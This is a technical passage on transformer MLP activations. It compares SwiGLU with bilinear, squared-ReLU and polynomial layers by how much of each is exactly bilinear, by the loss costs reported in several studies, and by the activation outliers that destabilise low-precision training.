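For squared ReLU, the corresponding identity is max(0, z)² + max(0, −z)² = z², so adding the MLP's outputs at x and −x gives D(Gx ⊙ Gx). Each hidden entry then contributes the square (g·x)², which has only one non-zero eigenvalue, whereas a general bilinear entry has two. Subtracting ½z² from the activation leaves ½z|z|. In an ungated MLP with GELU or ReLU, subtracting the output at −x from the output at x gives DGx, so the part obtained exactly is only linear.

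Biases break the identity, because changing the sign of x turns g·x + b into −g·x + b, which is not −z. Someone who has the weights, rather than only query access, can fix this by reversing the signs of the biases along with x. The sum is then the bilinear layer with its biases included. None of the checkpoints that Shi and Fu tested has biases.

Caps on the hidden entries disrupt the identity more. With hard clipping, it still holds at any input x for which no hidden entry reaches the limit at either x or −x. A smooth cap alters every non-zero entry at least slightly, so the identity is only approximate when the entries are small and fails when they are large. Kimi K3 uses a smooth cap, so the identity doesn't hold exactly for it.

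The identity also applies to only one layer at a time. A transformer adds the MLP's output to the residual stream, so x becomes x + MLP(x) and −x becomes −x + MLP(−x). These sum to B(x) rather than zero, so the next layer's two inputs aren't negatives of each other. Running a whole model on negated embeddings therefore wouldn't produce the outputs of a bilinear model.

### How the gate changes with z

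A SwiGLU entry is swish(z)u, and its bilinear counterpart is zu. The SwiGLU entry is close to zero when z is large and negative, close to zu when z is large and positive, and about ½zu when z is near zero. A closer approximation to swish(z) near zero is z/2 + z²/4. The table gives each quantity before multiplication by u.

| z | swish(z) | z/2 | ½z·tanh(z/2) | z/2 + z²/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.07 | −2.00 | 1.93 | 2.00 |
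| −1 | −0.27 | −0.50 | 0.23 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 6.00 |

The third and fourth columns add up to the second. At z = 4, they have the same sign and their sum is close to z. At z = −4, they have opposite signs and about the same size, so they nearly cancel. An entry that is off has a large bilinear half and an almost equally large remainder, so Q can assign a strong interaction to a hidden entry that outputs almost nothing.

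If a layer's gate inputs were near zero on all text, or always large and positive, one bilinear layer could approximate it. One bilinear layer is not enough if the gate inputs move between these ranges, because the coefficient of zu changes from ½ to 1.

### The bilinear share of the output

Suppose that z and u are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and standard deviations s and 1. The two parts of the hidden entry are then uncorrelated, so their variances add. The bilinear part, ½zu, has variance s²/4, and the SwiGLU remainder has variance equal to the average of ¼z²tanh²(z/2). For s = 1, these variances are 0.250 and 0.106, so the bilinear part accounts for 70% of the total.

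| Standard deviation of z | SwiGLU | GeGLU | ReGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 75% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 59% | 50% |
| 2 | 57% | 52% | 50% |
| 4 | 51% | 50% | 50% |

For SwiGLU and GeGLU, the bilinear share approaches 100% as the gate inputs shrink and 50% as they grow. For ReGLU, it stays at 50% whatever their size, because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. A claim that SwiGLU is "70% bilinear" therefore means little without the size of the gate inputs.

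This scale matters in practice for nGPT, an NVIDIA training method that normalises both the activations and the vectors that make up the weight matrices to length 1. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) explain in *Training nGPT* that the model then needs trainable scaling factors in the MLP, because the inputs of GELU and SwiGLU must have a suitable size to preserve the nonlinearity. Two random unit vectors in 1,024 dimensions have a dot product with a standard deviation of about 0.03. By the table's formula, the bilinear share of SwiGLU would exceed 99.9% at that scale, and the gate would do almost nothing except halve the output. For squared ReLU, rescaling the input changes the size of the output but not which entries are active.

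These shares assume that the bilinear term has a coefficient of ½. Deleting φ and leaving everything else unchanged gives B(x) instead, and the identity turns the resulting error into something simple:

B(x) − MLP(x) = MLP(−x)

The error at x is the original layer's output at −x. If x and −x are equally likely, the mean squared error equals the layer's mean squared output, the same as if the layer were removed. Halving D as well leaves only the error R, which is 30% of the variance for SwiGLU at s = 1. So deleting the scalar function from a trained SwiGLU layer doesn't produce a good bilinear layer, even though that function is the only difference between the two formulas.

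### Why trained layers can differ from these figures

A trained gate's inputs may not be Gaussian, and z and u may not be independent. Shi and Fu's tests of SwiGLU give a rough idea of the scale. They used random inputs whose entries had a standard deviation of 0.04 to keep the gates near zero, about 4 to estimate the second derivatives, and 30 to push the gates to their limits. In a real layer, normalisation gives the input entries a typical size of around 1, before a learned rescaling. Random inputs of that size would probably leave most gates well short of saturation, and in that range the bilinear share is above 50%.

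But the vectors that a model produces from text are not random relative to its weights, since training shaped both together. StepFun found that a few experts in the deeper layers of Step 3.5 Flash developed extreme activations, and linked this to strong alignment between the gate and up projections. If z and u are nearly equal, the hidden entry is about z²·sigmoid(z), which behaves like squared ReLU at large z. An average over Gaussian inputs gives little information about these entries.

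The down matrix D can have an even larger effect. For a single hidden entry, the remainder is never larger than the bilinear half, so the bilinear share is at least 50% whenever inputs and their negatives are equally likely. A whole layer has no such minimum. Suppose that two hidden entries have the same up row w but opposite gate rows, g and −g. Their values are φ(z)u and φ(−z)u. There are two simple ways for D to combine them:

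| Combination | SwiGLU layer | Bilinear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | zu | 2zu |
| Sum | z·tanh(z/2)·u | 0 |

If D subtracts the entries, the SwiGLU layer is exactly bilinear. If D adds them, the layer still has a substantial output, but its bilinear half and every interaction matrix are zero. The two layers differ only by a sign in D. Trained layers could lie anywhere between these cases, and we can't tell where from the share for single hidden entries.

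For a particular layer without biases or caps, one can measure the figure directly by recording the layer's inputs on a sample of text, running the layer on each x and −x, and comparing the size of ½B with that of R. The two parts may be correlated on real text, so their variances need not sum to the total. Even a small remainder could matter to the model's output, because variance counts every output direction equally, while later layers may depend heavily on a direction with little variance.

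### Adding more polynomial terms

A polynomial can also capture part of R. Belrose and Rigg's closed-form method finds the least-squares polynomial for Gaussian inputs. It gives the following results for one hidden entry when z and u are independent with standard deviation 1.

| Layer | Bilinear term only | Best quadratic | Best cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 70% | 82% | 99.6% |
| GeGLU | 59% | 78% | 98.6% |
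| ReGLU | 50% | 82% | 97.7% |

The best quadratic for SwiGLU is about ½zu + 0.21u. This equals ½(z + 0.41)u, a bilinear hidden entry with a bias of 0.41 on the gate and half the usual output weight. The step from 70% to 82% therefore adds almost no difficulty to the analysis, since a bilinear layer with biases can still be written with a single interaction matrix for each output direction.

The best cubic, about 0.03u + ½zu + 0.175z²u, captures nearly all the variance, but cubic terms are harder to analyse. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, the quadratic terms for one output direction have about 8.4 million distinct coefficients, and the cubic terms have about 11 billion. The weight matrices still hold this information in compact form, but a cubic generally can't be split into perpendicular eigenvectors as Q can. Stacking layers adds to the difficulty, because the degree of the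 polynomial triples with each layer instead of doubling.

The 99.6% is also an average over inputs that are mostly small. At z = −4, the cubic gives 0.84u, but the true value is −0.07u. At z = −8, it gives about 7.3u, although the gate is almost completely closed. With a standard deviation of 1, inputs this large are so rare that they hardly affect the average. In a layer that occasionally produces extreme activations, the approximation could fail badly on those tokens.

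For a whole trained layer, the method can also handle inputs that are not centred on zero and correlation between z and u. A guarantee about every input would still need a bound on the error at the largest possible gate values.

### Whether the eigenvectors carry over

The eigenvectors of Q computed from a SwiGLU layer's weights may matter to the real layer even if they don't describe it completely. The blogger guydar proves in *Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc."* that directions with a strong effect in the bilinear counterpart keep at least half of their strength in SwiGLU. Strength is the size of the output divided by the squared length of the input. In a bilinear layer it depends only on the input's direction, and for a single output direction its largest value is the largest absolute eigenvalue of Q.

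The proof multiplies x by a number α. As α increases, each sigmoid approaches 0 or 1, so the SwiGLU output divided by α² approaches a sum over only some of the hidden entries in B(x). At −αx, the limits 0 and 1 swap, which leaves the sum over the other entries. The two sums add up to B(x), so at least one of them is at least half as large as B(x).

guydar points out that the argument needs inputs of unlimited length, which most architectures rule out. The x and −x identity removes this restriction. MLP(x) and MLP(−x) add up to B(x) at every length, so one of them must always be at least half as large as B(x). For an eigenvector v of length 1 with eigenvalue λ, the layer's outputs along r at v and −v add up to λ exactly. Their average is λ/2, whatever the gate does.

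This guarantee holds for v or −v, but we can't tell from it which one. Text may produce inputs only near the one where the effect is weaker. For example, if all the hidden entries that contribute to λ have gates that are closed at v, the eigenvector has little effect at v and nearly its full effect at −v, even though the eigenvalue is the same for both.

The bound is also one-sided. As guydar notes, the SwiGLU layer may have stronger directions that the bilinear analysis doesn't find. In the extreme case of the pair of hidden entries that D adds together, Q is zero but the layer's output can be large. Large eigenvalues therefore show which directions are worth examining, but not which can be ignored. Checking an eigenvector v takes two runs of the layer, on v and −v, each scaled to the length that inputs have in the model.

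## Choosing a polynomial MLP and what it costs in loss

Someone training a model from scratch can choose a polynomial or nearly polynomial MLP instead of approximating a SwiGLU layer afterwards, though this may affect the loss. The table lists six candidates, with z and u defined as before. Grade one MLPs are exactly polynomial, grade two are piecewise polynomial, and grade three are only approximately polynomial.

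| MLP | One hidden entry | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | z·u | One |
| Squared ReLU | max(0, z)² | Two |
| Untied squared ReLU | max(0, z)·max(0, u) | Two |
| PolyReLU | a₁max(0, z) + a₂max(0, z)² + a₃max(0, z)³ | Two |
| PolyNorm | a₁z/N₁ + a₂z²/N₂ + a₃z³/N₃ | Three |
| SQS-GLU | u·(z − 0.01·sign(z))/(1 + 0.5\|z\|) | Three |

Only the bilinear layer has a single interaction matrix per output direction that applies to every input. A squared ReLU layer has a separate matrix for each region of input space, equal to the sum of cᵢgᵢgᵢᵀ over the hidden entries with positive z.

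Untied squared ReLU replaces the square with a product of two separate projections, z and u, and applies ReLU to both. If z and u are independent and centred on zero, a hidden entry is non-zero on a quarter of inputs, compared with half for squared ReLU. The extra zeros don't make the layer easier to analyse. Adding a ReGLU layer's outputs at x and −x gives exactly zu per hidden entry, but the same sum for untied squared ReLU gives max(0, zu), so it doesn't isolate an exactly bilinear part to study.

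Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, designed SQS-GLU to train as well as SwiGLU while learning weights like those of a bilinear layer. Its gate, z/(1 + 0.5|z|), is close to z when z is small and levels off towards 2 or −2 when |z| is large. It is 0.67 at z = 1 and 1.33 at z = 4. The gate changes sign with z, so without biases the layer gives the same output at x and −x, as a bilinear layer does. But because of the division, the gate isn't a polynomial on any interval.

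*Polynomial Composition Activations* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PolyReLU and PolyNorm. Both are ungated, with trainable coefficients a₁, a₂ and a₃ that start at one third. They also have a trainable constant that starts at zero, which the table omits. PolyReLU includes ReLU and squared ReLU as special cases. PolyNorm has no threshold and divides each power by N₁, N₂ or N₃, the norm of the vector that holds that power of every hidden entry.

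PolyNorm is easier to analyse than its grade suggests. The layer isn't a polynomial, because its three lengths depend on the input, but if those three numbers are held fixed for a given token, it is exactly a cubic. The weights determine its linear, quadratic and cubic parts, and only the relative sizes of the parts change from token to token. An analyst could find eigenvectors for the quadratic part, as for a bilinear layer, but the cubic part would need other methods.

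Zhuo and colleagues avoid pure polynomials because a 1989 result shows that networks with polynomial activations can't approximate every continuous function. At a fixed depth, such a network has a fixed maximum degree, however wide it is. The result also covers bilinear layers. But twelve bilinear layers in a row already reach degree 4,096, so the theorem is little help in predicting whether this limit would hurt a deep language model's performance, and we need experiments to find out.

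### Removing the gate function in small models

Shazeer's 2020 comparison is still the usual evidence that bilinear layers nearly match SwiGLU. He based the models on T5-base, a transformer with a 12-layer encoder for input text and a 12-layer decoder for output text. He trained them for 524,288 steps to fill in missing segments of web text, matching parameters and computation across the MLP types. He also trained four models of each type for 65,536 steps to measure how much the loss varies between runs.

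| MLP | Loss after 65,536 steps (spread) | Loss after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 (0.005) | 1.677 |
| GELU | 1.983 (0.005) | 1.679 |
| Swish | 1.994 (0.003) | 1.683 |
| GLU | 1.982 (0.006) | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 (0.005) | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | 1.953 (0.003) | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 (0.010) | 1.636 |
| GeGLU | 1.942 (0.004) | 1.633 |

Switching from ReLU to SwiGLU lowers the final loss by 0.041, and switching to bilinear lowers it by 0.029, about 70% as much. The proportion is the same after the shorter training. Most of the benefit of a gated MLP in this experiment therefore came from multiplying two projections, and the rest came from the activation function φ.

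The remaining gap between bilinear and SwiGLU is 0.016 after the shorter training. If the spreads are standard deviations and the losses are four-run averages, this gap is almost three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The gap of 0.012 after the longer training is less certain because each of those results comes from one run. If the spread didn't change with training length, two runs of these layers would typically differ by about 0.011 by chance. By the same estimate, the final gap to GeGLU, 0.015, is more than twice the typical chance difference for that pair, while the gap to ReGLU, 0.003, is small enough to be due to chance.

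Neither the bilinear model nor the SwiGLU model was clearly better after fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks. The bilinear model had the highest exact-match score of all the variants on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, with 83.82 against 83.42 for SwiGLU. On the SuperGLUE collection of tasks, SwiGLU scored 74.56 and the bilinear model 73.81. Shazeer fine-tuned each model only once, and earlier repeated runs of the T5 baseline had standard deviations of 0.34 on SQuAD and 0.42 on SuperGLUE.

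Removing the sigmoid did much more damage in the convolutional networks that Dauphin and colleagues tested in 2016. On a benchmark of a billion words of news text, their bilinear network reached a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 61, and the GLU's was about 20 points lower. The GLU's loss was therefore lower by roughly 0.4, whereas in Shazeer's result the bilinear layer beats the GLU by 0.015. One plausible reason is that a transformer has other nonlinear parts. Dauphin and colleagues' network is linear up to the final softmax without its gates, whereas a transformer still has attention and normalisation in every block. If that is right, removing φ might do more damage in a model that also replaces softmax attention than it did in Shazeer's models.

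Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison on TinyStories with a six-layer transformer of about 30 million parameters.

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal epochs (passes through the data) | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

With equal data, SwiGLU's loss was 0.016 lower than the bilinear model's. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer epochs, so the bilinear model needed about 6% more data. Pearce and colleagues report that the results held at every size they tried. They don't give the spread between runs, but another experiment suggests that a gap of 0.016 is larger than chance variation at this scale. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), which used a different setup, reports a standard deviation in final loss of 0.0002 across three random seeds for 30-million-parameter SwiGLU models.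 At 9 million parameters, the standard deviation was 0.008.

With equal training time, the gap almost disappears because each bilinear step is faster. This speed advantage depends on the software. In a simple implementation of SwiGLU, the GPU writes z to memory, reads it back to compute swish, writes the result, and reads it again to multiply by u. These memory transfers take much longer than the arithmetic. A fused kernel, a single GPU program that does several operations while the numbers are still on the chip, removes most of them. SwiGLU would then take about as long per step as the bilinear layer, and the 6% would become extra training time for the bilinear model. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote.

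Abohwo and Mosen's timings of single gated layers support the footnote. With a batch of 2,048 and vectors of 256 entries, a forward and backward pass took 0.56 milliseconds with swish and 0.51 without φ, so removing φ saved 9%. With vectors of 2,048 entries, the times were 16.98 and 16.68 milliseconds, a saving of less than 2%, because matrix multiplications take most of the time in a wide layer. At that width, the SQS gate, which runs in a custom kernel, took 16.05 milliseconds. This was faster than using no φ, so the implementation mattered more than the function. Someone planning a large model should probably allow for the 6% rather than rely on faster steps.

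*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* found bilinear and SwiGLU MLPs about equal at about 500 million parameters. The models in the open-weight table are tens to thousands of times larger than that. Nobody appears to have published a scaling-law study that trains bilinear layers at several sizes above 500 million parameters and fits how the loss falls.

### Evidence for the other candidates

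Untied squared ReLU has the least support. In a 1,750-step test on a 124-million-parameter model, its validation loss was 3.603 to 3.607, compared with 3.592 for squared ReLU with the same number of parameters. Keeping the full hidden width gave it 1.5 times as many MLP parameters and made each step take about 18% longer, but the loss was still no better. The test used a learning rate and initial scale tuned for squared ReLU, so it may be unfair to the untied layer. Training pulled the two input matrices together when they started out unrelated, to a cosine similarity of about 0.77, and pushed them apart when they started out almost identical. The layer doesn't seem to settle on either a square or a product of unrelated projections, at least in a run this short.

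SQS-GLU has a better result on a smaller model. Abohwo and Mosen trained four-layer transformers, with vectors of only 128 entries, on TinyStories.

| Gate | Final loss | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SQS | 1.9020 | 7.63 |
| ReLU | 1.9021 | 7.65 |
| SwiGLU | 1.9042 | 7.73 |
| GELU | 1.9061 | 7.80 |
| Bilinear | 1.9065 | 7.80 |

The best and worst losses differ by only 0.0045, and Abohwo and Mosen give no spread between runs for this dataset, so the order means little. The perplexities also don't match the losses, since a loss of 1.902 would give a perplexity of about 6.7. The two columns probably come from different data. The differences were clearer on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, where Abohwo and Mosen averaged five runs. The bilinear network classified 84.6% of images correctly, SQS 86.2% and SwiGLU 86.8%.

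Abohwo and Mosen also computed eigenvectors from the SQS-GLU weights in image classifiers, as if the layer were bilinear, and compared them with those of a real bilinear network. The most important eigenvectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.95, and none fell below 0.5. This shows that the two layers learn similar weights, but not that the eigenvectors describe what SQS-GLU computes. At z = 4 the bilinear formula gives 4u and the SQS gate gives 1.33u, so the eigenvalues overstate the effect of inputs this large threefold. By contrast, the bilinear half of SwiGLU is an exact part of what SwiGLU computes.

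Zhuo and colleagues tested the polynomial activations in much larger dense models, with about 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens. They cut SwiGLU's hidden width to two thirds so that its parameter count matched that of the other models.

| MLP | Training loss | Average accuracy on six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.21 | 57.18% |
| GELU | 2.20 | 56.98% |
| SwiGLU | 2.19 | 57.47% |
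| PolyReLU | 2.17 | 58.22% |
| PolyNorm | 2.17 | 58.68% |

They then compared PolyNorm with SwiGLU in a mixture-of-experts model with about 7 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active on each token. After 200 billion tokens, PolyNorm's validation loss was lower on all 11 datasets, by 0.02 on average. PolyReLU also beat squared ReLU in the dense model. Raising PolyReLU's degree from two to three sped up training, but raising it to four gave no noticeable further gain and made numerical overflow more likely.

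A cubic without a gate can therefore beat SwiGLU at this size, which is some evidence that polynomials aren't inherently too weak. But neither activation is close to a bilinear layer. PolyReLU keeps ReLU's regions and adds a cubic term, so it is harder to analyse than squared ReLU. PolyNorm has no regions, but every layer can triple the degree, and its three divisors remain in all later computations. No deployed model in the open-weight table uses either activation. The result also depends on the whole recipe, including trainable coefficients and normalisation inside the layer, so it can't show how a plain quadratic would perform.

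### Squared ReLU at larger scale

Squared ReLU is the only candidate here that companies already deploy, and it has been tested in the largest controlled comparison. Loshchilov and Ginsburg trained NVIDIA's normalised nGPT models with squared ReLU and with SwiGLU at six sizes. All are mixture-of-experts models that combine attention with Mamba-2 layers, which also move information between positions. The largest has 30 billion parameters, 3.23 billion of them active per token. The two MLPs have the same number of parameters and use the same amount of arithmetic. The last column is calculated from the losses, using a method explained below.

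| Total parameters | Training tokens | Squared ReLU, validation loss | SwiGLU, validation loss | Gap | Extra compute for squared ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 88B | 1.5881 | 1.5820 | 0.38% | 7% |
| 2B | 140B | 1.4829 | 1.4734 | 0.64% | 13% |
| 4B | 215B | 1.3928 | 1.3859 | 0.49% | 10% |
| 7B | 310B | 1.3310 | 1.3224 | 0.65% | 13% |
| 14B | 560B | 1.2489 | 1.2371 | 0.94% | 19% |
| 30B | 1,000B | 1.1754 | 1.1658 | 0.82% | 16% |

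SwiGLU is better at every size, and the gap grows unevenly with model size. In training loss, it rises from 0.42% in the smallest model to 0.99% in the largest. Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that a 1% difference is equivalent to 20–25% faster pretraining. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower in their experiments, so the net advantage is 15–20%. They recommend SwiGLU as the default for nGPT.

The largest run doesn't reliably show whether the gap keeps growing, because the dataset had only about 500 billion unique tokens and the 30-billion-parameter model saw most of them at least twice. Models learn less from repeated text, and validation losses began to deviate from the earlier trend at 14 billion parameters. The validation gap then shrank from 0.94% to 0.82%. The absolute training gap was 0.0146 at the two largest sizes, and it grew as a percentage only because the loss fell.

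Loshchilov and Ginsburg didn't test a bilinear layer. Squared ReLU differs from SwiGLU in having a hard threshold and using the same projection for both factors. A bilinear layer has two separate projections, as SwiGLU does, but no way to switch an entry off. It might do better than squared ReLU if squared ReLU falls behind because its factors are tied, or worse if switching entries off smoothly helps. The table doesn't show which explanation is correct.

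It does show that a gap of less than half a percent in a small model can double in a larger one, so we can't assume that the small-model results for bilinear layers hold at frontier sizes. Gaps can also shrink. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) compares SwiGLU with a partially gated MLP called ParGLU. In one series of models, ParGLU's advantage fell from 0.017 at 137 million parameters to 0.003 at 649 million. In another, it fell from 0.013 to 0.003 and then rose to 0.009 at 1.03 billion. Each result comes from a single random seed, so some of this variation may be noise.

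### Turning a loss gap into data or compute

A loss gap of 0.01 means little to someone deciding whether to accept it. The useful figure is how much more training the worse model would need to catch up. If loss follows a power law in training compute C,

L = a·C^(−α)

then a model with loss L₁ needs (L₁/L₂)^(1/α) times as much compute to reach the lower loss L₂. Loshchilov and Ginsburg's reference curve has α = 0.054. For the 30-billion-parameter models, L₁/L₂ is 1.1754/1.1658, or 1.0082. Raising this to the power 1/0.054, which is about 18.5, gives 1.16. Squared ReLU would need about 16% more compute to match SwiGLU's validation loss. The training losses give 20%, the lower end of their estimate. Allowing for SwiGLU's slower steps, the advantage on validation loss comes down to about 11%.

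Because α is small, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, and the estimate of extra compute is sensitive to the value of α. Loshchilov and Ginsburg chose their curve by eye to represent the trend rather than fitting it to every point. Their smaller models have losses above the curve that fall faster than it predicts, so the table probably overstates the extra compute at those sizes.

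A scaling exponent from one kind of model can give badly wrong answers for another. Pearce and colleagues' losses of 1.337 and 1.321 have a ratio of 1.012, which would mean 25% more compute at α = 0.054, but they measured 6%. A small model trained on simple stories was still improving quickly with more data, so it could close the same relative gap with much less extra compute. Applied to Shazeer's final losses, the exponent gives about 14% more compute for bilinear than for SwiGLU, but the true figure could be far from that because the models, the task and the loss differ from those used to fit the exponent.

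One can avoid the problem by directly measuring how much more data the bilinear model needs. This means training the SwiGLU model for several lengths of time and finding the length at which its final loss equals the bilinear model's. Each length needs its own complete run, because most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, which makes the loss drop sharply. At a fixed model size, compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so 6% more data also means 6% more compute if a training step takes the same compute in both models.

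A team that wants exact weight-based analysis has to use the bilinear layer, which needs about 6% more data in a small model. Before committing to a large run, the team would need to train models with each layer at several sizes, tuning the learning rate separately for each, to see whether the percentage gap grows.

### Why gating helps, and whether φ is necessary

*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation in which the benefit of a gated MLP comes mainly from the multiplication. If it came mainly from φ, the small increase in loss from removing φ would be surprising and might not stay small at larger scale.

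The analysis covers a two-layer network in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is so wide that training barely moves each weight. Training then depends on a matrix K with one row and column per training example. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the output's gradients at examples i and j. When this entry is large, a training step that changes the output for one example also changes it for the other. For squared-error loss, each training step multiplies the error along an eigenvector of K by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue limits how high η can be, and the error along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue shrinks most slowly. The number of steps needed to reduce the error therefore grows with the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, called the condition number.

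Adding the up matrix U changes the kernel to approximately

K̃ᵢⱼ ≈ Kᵢⱼ·(xᵢ·xⱼ)/d

For random Gaussian inputs with d entries, the factor (xᵢ·xⱼ)/d is close to 1 when i = j and typically about 1/√d in size otherwise (around 0.03 for d = 1,000). The diagonal of the matrix stays about the same and the off-diagonal entries shrink, so training on one example interferes less with the others. Lyu and colleagues show that replacing ReLU with ReGLU lowers the condition number by a factor of order d.

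Their experiments are consistent with this. Gating lowered the condition number in GPT-2 and in an image transformer. In two-layer networks, the ungated version learned faster at first and the gated version then overtook it, as expected from the eigenvalues. At the same training loss, gated and ungated models had almost the same gap between training and test loss, so gating seems to help by speeding up optimisation.

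The theorem is for ReGLU, but the formula behind it allows any φ. Setting φ(z) = z makes the gated network bilinear, with a kernel proportional to (xᵢ·xⱼ)². Without U, the same network is linear and its kernel is proportional to xᵢ·xⱼ. U therefore contributes the extra factor of xᵢ·xⱼ whether or not φ is nonlinear. When the number of examples n is similar to d, Lyu and colleagues' approximation for the bilinear network's kernel gives a condition number of about 1 + n/d, which is the same order as their detailed estimate for ReGLU.

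Unlike ReGLU's kernel, the bilinear kernel must have some zero eigenvalues when there are more than d(d + 1)/2 examples, because a quadratic function of d inputs has only that many coefficients. Errors in the corresponding directions never shrink, since no quadratic can fit them. In this account, multiplication makes training faster, and φ lets a single layer fit more than a quadratic. This matches the 70% in Shazeer's table reasonably well, though a theory about two-layer networks whose weights barely change during training can't predict that figure.

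*Gating Enables Curvature* (2026) found a similar pattern in attention. Passing the attention output through swish improved accuracy modestly, while multiplying it by a learned sigmoid gate improved accuracy more. The experiment compares gating with a simple activation function, but it doesn't test multiplication alone because the gate contains a sigmoid.

Changing φ's shape instead of removing it barely affects the loss. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* replaced swish with MemGLU, whose gate doesn't stay open at large positive z. At 9 and 30 million parameters, the loss curves of MemGLU and SwiGLU were nearly indistinguishable once their output scales matched. The scaling curve of *PowLU* (2026), another replacement for swish, almost overlaps SwiGLU's. So the exact form of swish probably doesn't matter, but a model may still need some way to close a gate.

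*Divine Benevolence is an x²* gives φ a larger role. It analyses how fast the error falls as a single-input layer gains parameters. If the ReLU thresholds divide the input range into n pieces of width h = 1/n, the straight segments of a ReLU layer leave an error proportional to h², and the parabolic arcs of a ReGLU layer leave one proportional to h³. Doubling the number of parameters therefore cuts the error by a factor of four without a gate and eight with one. Fits to a smooth test function gave exponents of −2.18 and −3.12, close to the predicted −2 and −3.

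This construction fails without φ, because with no thresholds there are no pieces. However wide the layer is, its output is then a sum of products of two linear functions of one variable, which is a single parabola with three coefficients. In a language model, a quadratic has thousands of inputs and therefore millions of coefficients. This difference may explain why φ is essential in the toy problem, yet removing it from a transformer raises the loss so little.

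Gating also improves scaling less on real data than on smooth toy functions. On measurements of aerofoil noise with five inputs, the scaling exponent was −0.25 without a gate and −0.39 with one. On California house prices with eight inputs, it was −0.09 with or without a gate.

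## Keeping a multiplicative MLP stable in training

Multiplying two projections of the input helps an MLP learn faster, but it also makes large activations much larger. If both projections grow tenfold, their product grows a hundredfold. SwiGLU has the same problem when its gate is open, and several companies have added caps to keep this growth from disrupting training. The caps make the layer harder to describe with a polynomial. A bilinear layer may need even more control, because it has no gate that can close.

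### How large activations build up

Take one bilinear hidden entry zu, with z = g·x and u = w·x, and suppose that a larger entry would lower the loss on the input x. A gradient step adds a multiple of ux to the gate row g and the same multiple of zx to the up row w. The next time x appears, the two values are

z′ = z + ku and u′ = u + kz

where k depends on the learning rate, the length of x and how strongly the loss favours a larger entry. Each step multiplies the sum z + u by 1 + k and the difference z − u by 1 − k. With k = 0.02, an entry that starts at z = 1 and u = 0 reaches z = 3.69 and u = 3.56 after 100 steps, so the product rises from 0 to about 13. The two rows have also become more alike, because both moved in the direction of x. Normally k shrinks as the model learns to predict the token, and the growth stops.

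A SwiGLU entry with an open gate follows nearly the same equations.

Aligned rows make large products much more common, even if the rows do not get longer. Suppose z and u are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Then |zu| exceeds 16 on about one in 46 million inputs if z and u are independent, and on about one in 16,000 if the rows are identical, so that z = u.

In *Step 3.5 Flash*, a 196-billion-parameter model, some expert activations kept growing to extreme values. This affected only one or two experts per layer in the deeper part of the model. StepFun traced the problem to very common pairs of tokens. An expert can specialise in one such pair, so that the first token is enough to predict the second. The model normalises the residual stream before the final prediction, so an expert with a large enough output determines the prediction almost alone. Increasing the output further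 makes the prediction slightly more certain, and nothing in the architecture sets a limit. As a check, StepFun took the vector that the router uses to choose tokens for an outlier expert and fed it to that expert. The expert's output alone gave roughly the right prediction for the second token.

The vectors Gx and Ux were about as long in these experts as in normal ones, so their lengths could not be used to identify the problem. The difference was in where the large entries fell. The element-by-element product of two vectors of lengths A and B has length AB/√n if both are spread evenly over n entries, but AB if each has all its length in the same single entry. For n = 1,000, the second product is about 32 times longer, although neither factor has grown. In the outlier experts, the length of the hidden vector was close to the product of the lengths of swish(Gx) and Ux, which is possible only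 if both are concentrated in a few shared entries.

StepFun also thinks its optimiser, Muon, made the problem worse. Normalisation shrinks the gradient as an outlier grows. In Adam, the older standard optimiser, a small constant damps updates from very small gradients, which can slow the outlier's growth. Muon lacks this damping because it gives all directions of each weight matrix's update about the same strength, however small the gradient is.

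### Low precision and loss spikes

Large activations are most harmful when training uses number formats with few bits. The usual FP8 (eight-bit) format for activations has a maximum of 448, which a hidden entry exceeds when z and u are both 22, and the FP4 (four-bit) format has a maximum of 6. Training software therefore divides each block of numbers by a scale factor before storing it. If the software chooses that factor from recent steps, a sudden outlier can still overflow.

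Even without overflow, an outlier reduces the precision of the other entries in its block. FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If the largest entry in a block is 10,000 and the scale factor maps it to 6, the smallest non-zero magnitude is about 833, and every entry smaller than about 417 in magnitude becomes zero. If the largest entry is 100, only entries smaller than about 4 become zero.

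The backward pass has the same problem, because the gradient for z contains a factor of u and the gradient for u contains a factor of about z. *PowLU* found extreme values in both the activations and the gradients of a 7.9-billion-parameter SwiGLU model after 400 billion tokens. When a larger SwiGLU model was trained in FP8, its loss began to spike after about 76,200 steps. The same model trained in BF16, a 16-bit format with a far wider range, stayed stable and had a lower loss.

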